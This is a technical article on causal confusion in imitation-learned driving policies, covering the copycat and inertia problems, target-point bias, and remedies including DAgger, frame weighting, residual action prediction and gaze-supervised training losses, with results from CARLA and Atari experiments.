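Testing on new recordings doesn't expose the problem, because a human driver operated the light in those too. The recordings show how often drivers brake when the light is on, $P(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})$, which is nearly always. If someone else switched the light on, drivers would brake no more often than usual, but the recordings don't show this second probability, which statisticians write as $P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))$. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can correctly predict the expert's actions under such interventions only if it has identified their true causes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) adds that when hidden factors influence the recorded actions, recordings generally can't reveal the expert's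 policy without further assumptions.

Losses on planned paths have a further weakness. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from the autonomous-driving research group KE:SAI, notes that a plan that changes speed within its lane can be further from the human path, on average, than one that swerves off the road. Suppose the human drives straight at 10 metres per second, and the policy plans eight positions half a second apart. A plan that stays in the lane at 8 metres per second has an average error of 4.5 metres. A plan that keeps the speed but drifts 3.5 metres sideways onto the pavement has an average error of about 2 metres.

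### More information, worse driving

The brake light example is a thought experiment. De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on simpler tasks: MountainCar, a toy problem where a weak car has to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two policies with the same network design and demonstrations. One policy also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or, in the Atari games, as a small symbol on the screen.

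Both policies reached almost zero error on new demonstrations. When they performed the task themselves, the policy with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to match the other, or never matched it. In Pong, it had the lower error on new demonstrations but scored fewer points.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained two driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both policies received an overhead view of the street, and one also received the car's recent positions.

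| | With history | Without history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity on new recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicted the expert's actions. It can't be below 1, so these values are probably its logarithm, which ranks the policies in the same order. Adding history improved the prediction, but the car drove only about half as far and collided almost twice as often.

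Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, because it would have made the predictions on new recordings worse. De Haan and colleagues call the results strong evidence of causal confusion. The results fit that explanation, but the spreads for interventions and collisions are wide, and the comparison doesn't show which cue the policy relied on.

Seeing earlier images can improve a policy's driving even if the policy is still confused about causes. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained policies in CARLA without giving them the car's speed. In dense traffic, the policy completed 13.1 of 100 routes with only the current image and 34.1 with six earlier images as well. It needed the earlier images because a single image doesn't show how anything is moving, but it also used them to copy its own past actions.

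### Why repeating the last action scores well

Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains ten separate braking episodes of 20 frames each. Policy A repeats whatever the driver did in the previous frame. It is wrong only when the action changes, so it misses all ten onsets and all ten releases but is still 98% accurate. Policy B ignores the previous action and predicts from the road scene, with a random error on 3% of frames. It catches 9.7 of the ten onsets on average but is only 97% accurate, so training selects policy A.

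Recording more often makes this worse. At twice the frame rate, the same drive has 2,000 frames but still only 20 changes, so policy A is now 99% accurate.

If a policy has both cues but judges each frame separately, the most accurate way to combine them still misses every onset. In about 800 of the 1,000 frames, the driver was not braking a moment earlier. Ten of these are onsets, and policy B's reading of the road correctly indicates braking in 9.7 of them. It also wrongly indicates braking in 3% of the other 790, or 23.7 frames. A signal to start braking is therefore right only 29% of the time, and ignoring it gives fewer errors unless the error rate in reading the road falls below 1.25%. The training has worked as designed here, and a longer run wouldn't help.

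Driving data has the same structure. Chuang and colleagues used CARLA100, which contains 100 hours of simulated driving by a scripted expert. Each action consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for acceleration. The squared change in action from one frame to the next was below 0.001 in 68.8% of frames, and 0.1 or more in only 9.0%.

In a recording, policy A always brakes one frame after the human, because it copies what the human did in the previous frame. At ten frames per second, that is a delay of a tenth of a second. When policy A controls the car, there is no human braking to copy, so it never brakes. Real policies are less extreme, but Chuang and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which the expert brakes on seeing a pedestrian and a policy with the copycat problem brakes late or not at all.

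Late braking can have other causes, though. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes two policies that kept accelerating towards a junction although a fire truck was already visible on the crossing road. The paper suggests that the training data contained mostly successful crossings and too few examples of such hazards. A policy trained without any examples that require stopping at a junction will not stop there, whether or not it copies its last action.

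### Cars that stay stopped

The same shortcut appears when the car is stationary, where it is called the inertia problem. A 30-second wait at a red light, recorded ten times a second, gives 300 frames in which the car stands still and one in which it moves off. A policy that learns to stay stopped whenever it is stopped will match almost every recorded frame, but when it drives the car, it may never move off after the light turns green.

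*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) counts a drive as an inertia failure if the car has almost zero speed for at least 15 seconds before time runs out. Chuang and colleagues found that many of their history-based policy's failures were of this kind. In one example, the policy correctly stops for a pedestrian but stays stopped after the pedestrian has gone.

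A remedy for inertia can work simply by making the car apply more throttle. A policy that always drives at a constant speed, for example, would have no inertia. Samsami and colleagues warn that more throttle lowers the inertia rate but raises the collision rate, so they report both rates and their sum.

### Steering at the navigation point

A policy also needs a route. In CARLA, this is a list of target points, which are map coordinates up to 200 metres apart, according to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024). Because the expert drove through these points, a policy can get a low loss by steering at the next one without using much information about the road.

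Suppose the next point is just round a corner, 20 metres ahead and 20 metres to the right. Driving straight at it, at 45 degrees, would take the car across the pavement.

*Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (Jaeger, 2023) showed that this shortcut can also help, because steering towards the next target point brings a policy back after it has drifted out of its lane. This makes the bias easy to miss in closed-loop tests, because it hides steering errors on straight roads and causes trouble mainly where the direct line to the point leaves the road.

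The route is a real reason to turn, unlike the dashboard light, which is never a reason to brake. Training therefore can't hide the target point entirely. Training has to teach the policy to use the target point to choose a road and the camera to stay on it.

*LEAD* (2025) reports that the bias persists with existing remedies, and attributes it to too little information about the intended route and poor integration of that information into the network. A September 2026 lecture by Andreas Geiger, summarised in KE:SAI's *Talks*, adds another cause, a mismatch between the expert and the policy trained to imitate it. In CARLA the expert is a program with access to the position of every object, so it brakes for hazards that aren't visible in the policy's camera images. The policy then learns to associate the braking with a visible cue that didn't cause it. Restricting the expert to what the policy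 can see and adding more target points sharply reduced infractions.

### Letting the policy act

The most direct way to find out whether a cue matters is to break its connection with the expert's action. De Haan and colleagues do this by first training a single network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs:

$$\pi_g(x)=f_\phi\big([\,x\odot g,\ g\,]\big)$$

The mask $g$ contains a 1 for each input the policy may use and a 0 for each it may not, and training draws a new random mask each time. Each mask is a guess about which inputs are causes. The researchers then let the policy perform the task with different masks, record the rewards, and use linear regression to find which inputs raise the reward. The linear model avoids trying all $2^n$ masks, about a billion for the 30 variables they extracted from each Pong image.

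On MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol that showed the previous action. De Haan and colleagues also tried asking the expert what to do where the masked policies disagreed most. This worked on MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

The method depends on each variable describing one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar variables, the reward after trial runs fell from −137 to −145, and the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. A camera image doesn't have separate variables for the pedestrian and the brake light. The researchers say they tested their solution only in simple settings.

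DAgger, an older and more common method, needs no masks. The policy drives, the expert labels each situation the policy reaches with the correct action, and these labels are added to the training data. This directly addresses the copycat problem. If the policy fails to brake throughout the ten episodes in the example above, the expert supplies 200 frames in which the previous action was "drive" and the correct action is "brake", compared with ten in the original recording.

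In Chuang and colleagues' experiments, 150,000 expert labels raised the number of completed routes in dense traffic from 34.1 to 42.7. In a new town, the number rose from 27.0 to 34.0 in regular traffic but fell from 15.3 to 12.0 in dense traffic.

Asking a person for 150,000 labels is impractical, and no driver should have to demonstrate braking from a position where the policy has already braked too late. Recent work therefore replaces the human expert with an automated one. *OPTED* (2026) trains a teacher in a simplified simulator that uses map data without rendering images. The policy then drives from camera images, and the teacher labels the situations the policy gets into. *LaWanle* (2026) measured how much such labels matter for turning at junctions. Its policy passed 50.9% of the turns in one set after training on recordings and 75.9% after further training in a simulator. Leaving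 out the samples labelled from the policy's own driving lowered scores by 9 to 15 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning can replace human driving demonstrations entirely.

### Remedies for recorded data

Several remedies change only how the model is trained and need no new driving data. Chuang and colleagues compared some of them in CARLA, with three training runs per method. The table shows the number of completed routes, out of 100 in the training town.

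| Method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic | Dense, new weather | Dense, new town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current image only | 37.6 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| With history | 67.1 | 34.1 | 6.0 | 15.3 |
| Expert labels (DAgger) | 69.7 | 42.7 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| History dropout | 70.1 | 35.6 | 16.7 | 11.3 |
| Weighting of frames where the action changes | 74.4 | 41.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Residual action prediction | 78.1 | 52.0 | 19.0 | 25.7 |

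Weighting gives more influence to frames in which the expert's action changes quickly. In the worked example, counting each of the 20 changes three times is enough to favour policy B, which then has about 31 weighted errors, compared with 60 for policy A. The best combination of the two cues now starts braking when the road seems to require it, including in the 23.7 cases where the road has been misread. Only more accurate road reading can avoid this trade-off.

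In dense CARLA traffic, weighting did about as well as expert labels without needing an expert. But its gain of 7.8 routes over the plain history policy is not certain, because the standard deviations were 7.5 for the plain policy and 6.2 for the weighted one.

Residual action prediction uses two networks. The first receives the past and current images and learns to predict only the change in the expert's action,

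$$r_t=a_t-a_{t-1}$$

Repeating the last action is useless for this task because it amounts to predicting no change. The second network receives the current image and the first network's internal features, and outputs the action. A stop-gradient prevents the second network's loss from altering the first network, since training could otherwise reintroduce the previous action into those features.

This method scored best in every column, but one of Chuang and colleagues' ablations casts doubt on their explanation. They retrained the first network to predict the previous action itself, which should give the second network the cue it is supposed to do without. This version still completed 47.0 routes in dense traffic, compared with 52.0 for the full method and 34.1 for the plain history policy. About 70% of the improvement remained, so most of it may come from splitting the network in two.

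Dropout hides random parts of the input so that a policy can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Hiding past images half the time made almost no difference in the training town. Object dropout instead hides everything that belongs to one object. De Haan and colleagues tested something similar by hiding variables that roughly described parts of the scene, but in the Atari games it helped only in UpNDown. Both kinds of dropout can also teach the policy to brake in response to another cue, because they may hide the pedestrian while the label remains "brake".

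*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* trains the network to predict the car's speed as well as the action, which encourages it to learn which features of the image go with driving fast or slowly. Samsami and colleagues compress an overhead view of the street into 128 variables, select those that appear to cause the car's speed (only two did), and predict the next speed from these alone. Compared with earlier methods, their system reduced inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%.

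The results are good, but the selection test, Granger causality, is weaker than its name suggests. It counts a variable as a cause if the variable's past values improve the prediction of the speed. A brake light could pass that test, because it comes on just before the car slows down. Samsami and colleagues acknowledge that the test identifies true causes only if the data include every variable that could influence the speed.

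Each of these remedies either requires someone to suspect the right cue beforehand or hides cues blindly. A recording of where the driver looked might supply some of the missing information.

### An open recipe against two shortcuts

In November 2026, KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* presented a complete training recipe intended to address both the copycat problem and target-point bias. The 68-million-parameter policy receives the current front-camera image, the image from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. KE:SAI trained it on about 1,800 hours of public driving data in under a day, using one machine with eight GPUs.

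The main idea is to withhold the cues the network might rely on too heavily until it can do without them. In the first stage, the network learns only to recognise the road and the objects on it. The second stage adds the planner and the car's speed but no target points, so the policy has to use the images to follow the road. The third stage adds the target points and freezes the part of the network that interprets the images.

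Even then, training drops each target point with a probability of 91%. The chance that all three are missing is

$$0.91^3\approx 0.75$$

so in three-quarters of the samples the policy still has to drive from the camera images and the speed. This looks like the opposite of *LEAD*'s remedy, which was to supply more target points. The two are compatible, because closely spaced points make following them less dangerous, while dropout makes the policy less dependent on them.

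Withholding the route creates a new problem at forks. If half the recorded drivers went left and half went right, a loss based on average distance favours a path down the middle. KE:SAI therefore uses a diffusion planner, which learns the range of possible paths and picks one of them.

With the same amount of computing, the staged order did better than the simpler design of giving the planner target points from the start. KE:SAI also credit the diffusion planner, the target-point dropout and the earlier camera image. They have published a log of more than 50 experiments, including the ones that failed, which is rare in this field and should save other researchers from repeating them.

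In KE:SAI's own results, the policy beats NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which trained on 80,000 hours of driving, in the AlpaSim simulator, and on six benchmarks it matches the best published policies that also learned only by imitating human driving. Benchmark scores don't measure how much of the improvement comes from removing shortcuts. One shortcut also remains partly available, because the planner receives the car's speed from the second stage onwards and the loss doesn't prevent it from predicting that the speed will stay the same. The hope is that a network that already recognises the road can use what it sees as easily as it can use the speed.

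### Testing which cue a policy uses

A cue test extends Biswas's method of blurring one image region to anything the policy receives, such as its speed or past images. For $M$ test frames, the average effect of cue $c$ is

$$\Delta_c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big|\pi(o_i)-\pi(o_i^{\,c})\big|$$

where $o_i^{\,c}$ is the same observation with only that cue changed. No human data are necessary, and the test works on a finished policy.

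A large effect is not always a fault. A car at 50 km/h has to brake earlier than one at 20 km/h, so its speed should affect the action. It is more informative to vary the suspect cue and the real reason for braking together. In this invented example, a policy outputs a braking force between 0 and 1:

| | Past frames show the car driving | Past frames show the car braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear road | 0.02 | 0.90 |
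| Pedestrian in the road | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Adding the pedestrian raises the braking force by 0.04 on average, while changing the driving history raises it by 0.89. This policy hardly responds to the pedestrian, but it would still score well on a recording in which most braking frames follow other braking frames.

Chuang and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy would have kept it moving, and replaced all the past images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. The plain history policy then stopped in 40.88% of cases, compared with 22.96% with frame weighting and 16.18% with residual action prediction. Both remedies reduced the copying but did not eliminate it.

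Freezing the images makes both the policy's own car and every other vehicle appear to stop, so the test changes more than one cue. A policy might have good reason to hesitate if the car ahead suddenly appears to be parked. A cleaner test would use a simulator to change only the apparent motion of the policy's own car. A control, such as changing a patch of sky of the same size, also helps because networks can react to any image that looks unnatural.

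To test reliance on target points, a researcher can move a point a few metres off the road and see whether the planned path follows it. For obstacles, comparing the model's driving on two almost identical routes works well. Geiger's lecture describes Fail2Drive, a set of 100 paired CARLA routes with 30 unfamiliar objects and 70 new scenarios. Leading policies ignored some of the new obstacles, and some of their apparent skill at avoiding obstacles turned out to be memorisation.

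Cue tests show what a policy depends on, but not whether it brakes in time, so the researcher also scores action onsets, the frames in which the expert starts to brake, release the brake or turn. The score is the share of these frames the policy gets right. In the worked example, policy A scores 0% and policy B scores 97%. Frames with no change need a separate score, because a policy that brakes constantly would get every braking onset right.

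If onset scoring gives the policy half a second to react, policy A gets full marks, because it is only a tenth of a second late on recorded data. To stop the recording from revealing when the driver brakes, the researcher holds the speed and any other record of past actions fixed from just before each onset, while the current image continues to change. Policy A then never brakes, however long the researcher waits.

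## Adding gaze to the training loss of a driving model

One way to use gaze against causal confusion is to add a second term to the driving policy's loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{action}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{gaze}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the usual behaviour-cloning loss. The second measures how far something inside the policy, such as its internal attention, departs from the driver's gaze, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The behaviour-cloning loss can't distinguish a policy that brakes for the pedestrian from one that brakes for the dashboard light, but the gaze term can if the driver looked at the pedestrian and the second policy's internal attention is on the dashboard.

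Once trained, the policy does not need gaze data to drive. Researchers can also train it partly on recordings without gaze data by leaving the gaze term out of the loss for those frames.

The most obvious way to add gaze to the loss is to train the network to predict the driver's gaze as well as the action. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* describes a policy of this kind, called GRIL, for a simulated drone that searches for a vehicle. But a network can predict gaze from features that its action output ignores. Three later methods work directly on the features or attention weights that the policy uses to compute its action.

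### Blurring the image inside or outside the gazed region

In *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues tried to fix an existing CARLA policy called Learning by Cheating. The name refers to its training, in which a teacher with a perfect overhead map of the street supervises a student that has only camera images. The student sometimes ran red lights or failed to set off on green, and it also set off on red when the opposing traffic began to move. The researchers blurred different parts of the image at a moment when the car was waiting at a red light, and blurring the base of the traffic light changed the output most.

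Their gaze loss uses the same blurring in training:

1. Seven drivers follow road signs through the simulated towns in virtual reality. Software discards the saccades and pools the fixations from the last 15 seconds into an attention map, which contains at most 30 gaze points.
2. For each training frame $x$, the method makes two altered copies. In $x^{\text{out}}$ everything outside the gazed region is blurred, and in $x^{\text{in}}$ only the gazed region is.
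3. The network processes all three versions, and the method measures the distance $d$ between the internal features of the original and those of each copy.
4. The loss is positive unless blurring the gazed region changes the features more than blurring the rest does, by at least a margin $m$:

$$L_{\text{gaze}}=\max\big(0,\ d(x,x^{\text{out}})-d(x,x^{\text{in}})+m\big)$$

Suppose the margin is 1, and the features move by 0.8 when the surroundings are blurred and by 0.5 when the gazed region is blurred. The loss is then 1.3. If training changes these distances to 0.2 and 1.4, the loss is zero and the term has no further effect. This description is the one to follow when reimplementing the method, because one passage of the paper swaps the symbols for the two copies. Following that passage literally would train the policy to ignore whatever the driver looked at.

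This is close to a direct test of reliance, but the loss measures the effect on the model's internal features, not on its braking. Blurring also removes objects imperfectly. A blurred red light may still be visible as a red smudge, which is enough for a driver to know to stop. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that blurred images are unlike normal ones and suggest deleting objects instead. They also concede that some causes, such as the lighting, don't belong to any group of pixels, and that the method ignores what drivers notice only in peripheral vision.

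Pooling gaze over 15 seconds also spreads the gaze points for a moving object widely, since a walking pedestrian can move more than 20 metres in that time. This doesn't happen with a traffic light, because the simulator records gaze as a point in the three-dimensional town.

Motion sickness and recording faults left 17 usable drives, about 70 minutes in all. Biswas and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the finished policy instead of training a new one. They used either the human drives alone or those drives plus about 600 minutes driven by a program, and they switched off the gaze term for the program's frames. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1.

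They tested the results on Longest6, a set of 36 long CARLA routes in six towns. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. Overlap is the area marked by both the driver's gaze and the policy's blur map, divided by the area marked by either.

| Fine-tuning data | Loss | Driving score (max. 100) | Overlap with gaze |
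| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human drives | Gaze only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human drives | Action and gaze | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Mixture | Action only | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Mixture | Action and gaze | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Drives with synthetic gaze | Action and gaze | 10.76 | 0.13 |

The two mixture rows give the fairest comparison because they differ only in the gaze term, which added 1.8 points. That is a 23% gain on a very low base, and it could be partly chance, since the paper gives no repeated training runs or measure of spread. Biswas and colleagues chose this weak policy deliberately. A newer one, Transfuser, scored only 0.53 when trained on a similar amount of data, and its special rules for restarting a stopped car would have made the effect of gaze harder to isolate.

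The policy trained on gaze alone matched drivers' gaze best but could hardly drive. The policy that drove best in the table was trained with synthetic gaze, which a small program generated by choosing one object at a time, preferring the vehicle ahead, then pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights. This policy matched real gaze no better than the original policy did. Some of its advantage in driving may come from the driving data, because the table doesn't include a policy trained on the same drives without the synthetic gaze.

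In a shorter version published in 2024, Biswas and colleagues warn against learning from just any driver. They excluded people who had held a licence for less than a year, and write that a system for real roads would need a much stricter standard, with several independent raters checking the drives for safety.

### Matching activations to a gaze mask

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, compare the policy's activations with gaze directly, which needs one pass through the network's image encoder instead of three. They first turn the gaze points around frame $i$ into a mask:

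$$\bar g_i=\sum_{j=-k}^{k}\alpha^{|j|}\,\mathcal N\big((x_{i+j},y_{i+j}),\ \gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|}I\big)$$

Each gaze point $(x_{i+j},y_{i+j})$ becomes a round bump of width $\gamma$. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are below 1, points further away in time get weaker and wider bumps. The bumps are added together, and the sum is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Adding them makes a long fixation count for more than a glance, and saccades mostly fade out by themselves. Palazzi and colleagues' maps instead keep only the highest bump at each pixel.

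Past frames belong in the mask because drivers remember what they have just seen, and future frames belong there because people tend to look at things shortly before those things become important. The future gaze is available because training happens after the recording.

For driving, Banayeeanzade and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8, $\beta$ to 0.99 and $\gamma$ to 30. A gaze point five frames away then has a third of the weight of one in the current frame and a bump only 5% wider, so $\alpha$ causes nearly all the fading. The images are 320 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees. If $\gamma$ is in pixels of these images, as it appears to be, the bump has a standard deviation of 5.6 degrees. That is about six times the width of a pedestrian 30 metres away, so the mask marks a part of the street more than a person.

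The network's side of the comparison comes from its last convolutional layer, which outputs a coarse grid with many numbers (channels) in each cell. The method takes their absolute values and averages them within each cell. A softmax then makes the cells sum to one, and the result is enlarged to the size of the image. With $\psi$ for the image encoder, $\phi$ for these steps and $M$ for the number of pixels, the gaze loss is

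$$L_{\text{gaze}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\phi(\psi(o_i))-g_i\big\|^2$$

In the loss as printed, the mask and the network's map are on different scales. Take a grid of 100 cells in which the mask is 1 in ten cells and 0 elsewhere. The network's map has to sum to one, so the lowest possible loss is 0.081, with 0.1 in each of the ten cells. A completely even map gives a loss of 0.098. Most of the loss therefore remains even with the best possible map, and a value that hardly falls during training doesn't mean the term has failed. The code may rescale one of the maps, which is worth checking before reusing a published weight.

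### Does invariant gaze make a policy robust?

Banayeeanzade and colleagues support their method with a short proof. They divide the factors that produce the image into causes $s$, which a good driver needs, and confounders $t$, which are only correlated with the action. A policy is robust if its actions stay the same when the confounders change and the causes are held fixed.

The first premise is that gaze does not change with the confounders:

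$$P(g\mid do(s,t))=P(g\mid do(s,t'))$$

In the dashboard example, the driver looks at the same places whether the brake light is on or off. This is plausible for a small light that the driver has seen many times, but false for a billboard that draws the driver's eyes.

The second premise is that the image features can be recovered from the gaze. Formally, $g=\phi(\psi(o))$ and $\phi$ is invertible, so $\psi(o)=\phi^{-1}(g)$.

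The conclusion follows quickly. If $f$ is the part of the network that turns features into an action, then

$$\pi(o)=f(\psi(o))=f(\phi^{-1}(g))$$

The action now depends on the gaze map and nothing else. Since the confounders don't affect the gaze, they can't affect the action either.

The proof is valid, but the second premise rules out too much. Suppose a driver approaches a junction while watching the traffic light, and the recordings contain 50 frames with a red light and 50 with a green one, all with the same gaze map. Features recoverable from the map must be identical in all 100 frames, so the policy must take the same action on red and on green. It meets the definition of robustness because the dashboard light doesn't affect it, but the colour of the traffic light doesn't affect it either. Real gaze may differ a little between red and green, for example because drivers' eyes wander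 while they wait at a red light, but by then they have already stopped.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede most of this. They write that even experts get distracted by confounders, so the first premise doesn't always hold. They add that a policy that always outputs the same action is perfectly robust but useless, and that an encoder that keeps only gaze information would also lead to bad actions. They conclude that the encoder must keep more than gaze information, which means $\phi$ won't be invertible in practice.

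Training still includes the action loss because the gaze term only encourages strong activations around the traffic light. The action loss makes those activations differ between red and green, since only the colour predicts what the driver did. The gaze term allows this because it averages over the channels in each cell, so a red light can activate one set of channels and a green light another, with the same average.

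The same freedom removes the guarantee, because a weak activation over the dashboard may still carry one bit of information, whether the brake light is on, and later layers can amplify it. Each cell in a deep convolutional layer also draws on a wide area of the image, so information about the dashboard can reach a cell that lies under the driver's gaze. The proposition explains why the method might help, but it doesn't apply to the network that Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained.

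They also say that GABRIL isn't designed for the copycat problem. A mask over the image can't remove clues to the policy's past actions when those clues appear in the same place as the real reason to act. For instance, the growing image of the car ahead is both a reason to brake and a clue to the policy's speed.

### GABRIL's driving scores

For the driving experiment, people drove in the CARLA simulator at a desktop monitor with an eye tracker below it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues picked the ten tasks from the Bench2Drive benchmark with the greatest potential for causal confusion and recorded each 20 times. They discarded drives with collisions, distraction or unfinished routes. The final dataset has 200 drives totaling 71 minutes, or about 21 seconds per drive.

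They trained one model per method on all 200 drives and tested each on 40 routes sampled from the training tasks and on unseen routes with different weather and lighting. "Contrastive" in the table is the blurring method of Biswas and colleagues. AGIL needs a gaze map while the model drives.

| Method | Driving score, seen routes | Driving score, unseen routes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 49.68 | 17.03 |
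| GRIL | 49.59 | 25.27 |
| AGIL | 52.74 | 25.44 |
| Contrastive | 54.35 | 18.03 |
| GABRIL | 57.90 | 25.55 |

The 76% improvement claimed in the paper's abstract compares gains over behaviour cloning, but it is easy to misread as a comparison of scores. On seen routes, GABRIL gained 8.22 points over behaviour cloning and the contrastive method gained 4.67, so GABRIL's gain was 76% larger. GABRIL's score was 17% higher than behaviour cloning's and 7% higher than the contrastive method's.

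On unseen routes, GABRIL scored 8.5 points higher than behaviour cloning, and AGIL and GRIL scored within 0.28 points of GABRIL. Only one model was trained per method, so it is unclear whether even the larger differences would recur in another training run.

The Atari experiments in the same paper are statistically much stronger, with eight trained models for each method and game. Over 15 games, GABRIL scored on average 13.0% higher than behaviour cloning. Its advantage was 27.1% in confounded versions of the games, where the screen also showed the previous action. The contrastive method gained only 1.3% in the normal games and 0.6% in the confounded ones. OREO, a form of object dropout that uses no gaze, matched GABRIL's 13.0% gain in the normal games but gained only 11.3% in the confounded ones. In two games, GABRIL still performed reasonably well with only 20% of the gaze data.

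Gong, Bahrani and colleagues repeated the driving comparison on the same recordings in *AutoFocus-IL*. GABRIL's gain over behaviour cloning was similar, at 7.4 points on seen routes and 7.7 on unseen ones, but the two teams overlap, so this isn't an independent replication.

They also added a confounder by drawing small icons along the top of each image to show the previous action, with a red circle for braking and arrows for steering. They did this on existing recordings, so the drivers had never seen the icons, and the first premise of the robustness argument is guaranteed to hold.

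| Method | Seen, normal | Seen, with icons | Unseen, normal | Unseen, with icons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 47.83 | 32.77 | 12.20 | 8.83 |
| GABRIL | 55.23 | 40.66 | 19.94 | 19.72 |
| *AutoFocus-IL* | 62.36 | 44.73 | 30.17 | 26.76 |

A robust policy would score the same with and without the icons. On seen routes, GABRIL lost 14.6 points, nearly as many as behaviour cloning's 15.1. It still drove better than behaviour cloning, but the gaze term gave it almost no extra protection against this cue. On unseen routes, GABRIL's score hardly changed, which looks more like robustness. Each score comes from only 20 drives, and the standard errors reported for *AutoFocus-IL* are 3 to 4 points, so the drop on seen routes is much clearer than the stability on unseen ones.

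### Matching attention weights to object masks

A policy with a transformer already computes attention weights, so a loss can be applied to them directly. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao et al., 2024) did this with CIL++, a policy that receives three camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command. An image network turns each image into a grid of cells, and four transformer layers combine information across the cells of all three images.

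The targets come from simulator data, not human gaze. The CARLA simulator supplies the class and distance of everything in view, and a program marks vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders. It leaves out anything more than 20 metres away in towns with single-lane roads, or 40 metres in towns with multi-lane roads. Porres and colleagues describe this as an assumption about where a regular driver would look.

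The loss then takes three steps. The method shrinks the masks to the policy's grid and normalises them into one distribution $M$ over the cells. It averages the attention weights of the last transformer layer over its four heads (parallel sets of weights) and over the positions that attend, which leaves one number $A_j$ per cell. Finally it computes the KL divergence between the two, with the mask first:

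$$L_{\text{attention}}=\sum_j M_j\ln\frac{M_j}{A_j}$$

This loss weights each marked object by the number of cells it fills. A nearby car that fills ten cells gets ten times the weight of a pedestrian who fills one, though a safety engineer might want the pedestrian to get more weight than the car.

Porres and colleagues trained their model first on 14 hours of an expert program's driving in one town, then on 55 hours from six towns. They ran each test three times with different random traffic, so the ranges in the table show how much the result varies with the traffic, not between training runs.

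| Training data | Policy | Routes completed (%) | Driving score | Infraction factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 hours | CIL++ | 41.3 ± 8.1 | 60.5 ± 4.6 | 0.77 |
| 14 hours | With attention loss | 79.3 ± 13.0 | 85.7 ± 7.8 | 0.92 |
| 14 hours | With attention loss, noisy masks | 71.3 ± 6.1 | 80.4 ± 6.9 | 0.87 |
| 55 hours | CIL++ | 70.0 ± 5.0 | 36.5 ± 4.0 | 0.51 |
| 55 hours | With attention loss | 73.3 ± 5.8 | 58.2 ± 4.7 | 0.70 |

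Both groups of policies drove in new weather, but the 14-hour policies were tested in an unfamiliar town and the 55-hour policies on a different benchmark in Town 5, so scores are comparable only within each group. The attention loss produced by far the largest gains of the three methods. With only four hours of training data, the difference was even larger, and the policy completed 65% of routes with the attention loss and 16% without it. With 55 hours, the attention loss barely changed how many routes the policy finished but greatly reduced its infractions.

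The gain may come from learning to recognize objects rather than from guiding attention. To match the masks, the network has to find cars, pedestrians and lane markings, and Porres and colleagues observe that it learned to do so. Training the same network to outline these objects as an extra output would supply the same labels without adding a loss on the attention weights. They mention that such tasks could complement their method but don't compare the two.

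### Is an eye tracker necessary?

The results on CIL++ show that a policy can drive much better when its training includes information about which objects matter, even if that information comes from a fixed list of classes. Biswas and colleagues' results with synthetic gaze also support this conclusion, as does *AutoFocus-IL*, which replaces the eye tracker with a language model that accepts images. The language model receives 25 frames from a drive, describes the task and lists the objects that could matter. A detector tracks these objects, and the language model then picks the ones that explain the expert's action. This selection can drop a pedestrian on the pavement but should keep one in the road.

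*AutoFocus-IL* beat GABRIL by 7.1 points on seen routes and 10.2 on unseen ones. But Gong and colleagues changed the loss as well as the masks, so the comparison can't show whether the language model's masks are better than human gaze. Their loss penalises activations outside the mask but doesn't require strong ones inside it. Pooling over time also mattered a great deal, since with masks built from single frames the score on seen routes was 49.83, only two points above behaviour cloning.

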